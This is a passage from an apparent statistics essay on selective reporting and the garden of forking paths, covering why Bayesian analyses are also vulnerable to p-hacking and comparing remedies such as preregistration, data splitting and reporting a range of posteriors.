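Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that selection can be a problem even for researchers who analysed their data once, with a hypothesis they already had, though many of these researchers would say it doesn't affect them. They distinguish a researcher who tries many tests and reports the best from one who runs a single test but would have run a different one on different data. The second researcher can honestly deny fishing for results, but their choice of test still depended on the data.

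Gelman and Loken take their examples from psychology. One study reported that women were three times as likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The researchers combined the two colours, though a pattern in only one would also have fitted their theory. They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared it with all other days. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. In a third study, on men's arm size and their political views, an interaction became significant in the American sample only after the researchers dropped two survey questions they considered unreliable. Gelman and Loken accept that each choice may have seemed the only sensible one given the data.

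Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher tests it on equal numbers of men and women. Any of four results would fit the researcher's theory: an effect in everyone, in men only, in women only, or a difference between the sexes. Each comparison has a 5% chance of being significant, and the chance that at least one is significant is 13%. A researcher who looks at a plot and tests only the most striking comparison therefore gets a false positive 13% of the time, even though they run only one test.

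Gelman and Loken make this argument in frequentist terms, because a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. A Bayesian who models both sexes with a realistic prior can report the most striking comparison without a further correction. But Gelman and Loken say that a correct Bayesian result has to condition on all the comparisons, which an analysis of the most striking one alone does not do.

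Gelman and Loken also use Daryl Bem's experiment on extrasensory perception to show how much the prior matters. Participants guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With a flat prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 50% is over 99%. Gelman and Loken reject the flat prior because earlier attempts to find such effects had not been very successful. Under a normal prior centered at 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the probability falls to 83%. A prior that gives substantial weight to a rate of exactly 50% would lower it further.

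### Selective reporting with Bayesian tests

In *Posterior-Hacking*, Simonsohn (2014) tested whether Bayesian methods protect against selective reporting. He and two colleagues had earlier obtained an absurd result, that listening to the song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students 1.4 years younger, by checking the data as they came in, dropping a condition and choosing a convenient control variable. When Simonsohn analyzed the selected result with a Bayesian program, the 95% interval supported the effect about as strongly as the ordinary confidence interval did.

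He then simulated experiments that compared two group means when there was no real difference. The simulated researcher could use four tricks:

- start with 20 people per group and add 10 more if the result was not yet good enough
- choose among three outcomes
- drop a condition
- drop outliers

One version of the researcher wanted a p-value below 0.01. The other wanted a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of an effect.

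| Tricks used | False positives, p < 0.01 | False positives, Bayes factor > 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding people only | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| All four available | 20.1% | 20.8% |

The Bayesian reply differs between the two rows. If a researcher adds people and reports all of them, a Bayes factor of 3 still means that an effect is three times as probable as no effect, given equal prior odds and a correct prior for the effect. When there is no effect, a Bayes factor computed from all the data has at most a one in three chance of ever exceeding 3, however often the researcher checks. The rate of 1.8% is well within this limit. The other three tricks leave out outcomes, conditions or people, so the reported Bayes factor describes only part of the data.

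Suppose a researcher measures three outcomes with independent errors and gets estimates of 2.0, 0.1 and −0.2, each with a standard error of 1. The first outcome alone favours an effect of 2 over no effect by 7.4 to 1. If an effective treatment would raise all three outcomes by 2, the full results favour no effect by 9 to 1. If it would raise only one of them by 2, and nobody knew in advance which, the same results favour an effect by 2.5 to 1. Reporting all three outcomes corrects the exaggeration that comes from reporting only the first, but the conclusion still depends on how the analyst assumed the effects on the outcomes are related. Senn found the same kind of dependence with his compounds.

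*Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (Giordano, 2025) divides such errors into misleading summaries and wrong likelihoods. A summary is misleading, for example, if the analyst reports the largest of many posterior means as if that parameter had been chosen in advance. To illustrate a wrong likelihood, Giordano imagines an assistant who keeps drawing data until a value lands very close to 20 and passes on only that value. This rule admits only the observed data, so the correct posterior is again the prior.

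This second conclusion holds only if all the draws are measurements of the same θ. Giordano initially gives each draw its own independent θ, as in Mandel and Rinott's second case, where the ordinary posterior needs no correction. Someone who measures many different objects until one measurement is 20 has probably found an object whose true value is near 20, unless such objects are very rare.

Giordano also explains why Bayesians came to be seen as immune to the problem. In 1963, Edwards, Lindman and Savage argued that a researcher's reason for stopping does not matter, but their argument concerned researchers who keep all the data they have collected. Their only example of a case where stopping does matter was a joke about a naturalist whom lions chase away from a watering hole before any lion drinks. Selective reporting provides the serious example they lacked. A Bayesian textbook by Andrew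 Gelman and colleagues, which Simonsohn quotes, covers selective reporting by requiring that the observed data "should include information on how the observed values arose".

### What each remedy requires and costs

None of the following remedies requires the analyst to know p(y) exactly.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report all the candidates | A list of the comparisons the data could have suggested | Readers have to combine the results themselves |
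| Fit one larger model | A prior for all the candidates and how they are related | Difficult modelling, and sensitivity to the prior |
| Hold data back | Data that can be divided, and not looking at the second part | Wider intervals |
| Preregister | A complete plan before seeing the data | No confirmation of unexpected findings |
| Give a range of posteriors | Limits on what the rule could have been | The range may be too wide to settle the question |

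Reporting all the candidates is easy when the list is short and clear, as with ten treatments. It is harder after informal exploration, because the list has to include comparisons that the analyst never ran but would have run if the data had been different.

A larger model combines the candidates and gives a single answer. *Rejoinder* (2008), from a debate on checking Bayesian models, calls a full analysis of model uncertainty ideal but considerably harder than checking one model. Gelman and Loken recommend multilevel models but warn that the results can be sensitive to assumptions when comparisons are few.

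An analyst who holds back half the data can explore the other half informally and without limit, but the intervals become 41% wider. When there is only one measurement per treatment, the analyst can instead add normal noise to the measurements, explore the noisy values freely and condition on them in the final analysis. García Rasines and Young note that this method is also useful when the exact threshold is unknown.

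The noise method relies on assumptions about the errors. Neufeld and colleagues tried a version for count data on cells that were supposed to all be one type, and it still gave too many small p-values, probably because the assumed distribution was wrong. Ordinary splitting does not work there, because clustering half the cells does not determine which cluster each of the other cells belongs to.

Preregistration satisfies Mandel and Rinott's condition if the plan includes the prior and the loss function as well as the model. The plan can also let the analysis depend on the data, as in "analyse men and women separately if they differ by more than two standard errors", because the analyst can calculate s(θ) from the written rule. Gelman and Loken say they could hardly preregister most of their own work, because they often study elections and public opinion using data they already know well,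 and their most important hypotheses came from looking at data.

Where new data are easy to collect, they suggest exploring in one experiment and preregistering a second. They describe a research team that found a large effect of political attitudes on perception and then repeated the study with a fixed plan. If the effect was as large as the first study estimated, the second had more than a 99% chance of finding it, but its p-value was 0.59. Replicating every experiment would leave time for only about half as many original experiments, and wars and financial crises cannot be replicated.

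When the data have already been collected and none were held back, a range of posteriors may be the only option. In the earlier example with four possible effects and an estimate of 2.5, the posterior mean is 2.15 if the researcher would have reported any estimate. If they would have reported only estimates above some cutoff, the mean could be as low as 1.17 when the cutoff is at most 1.96, and as low as 0.86 when it is at most 2.4. A company that needs a posterior mean of at least 0.5 can go ahead without knowing which of these rules applied. If it needs 1.5, the decision depends on what the researcher would have done with a smaller estimate.
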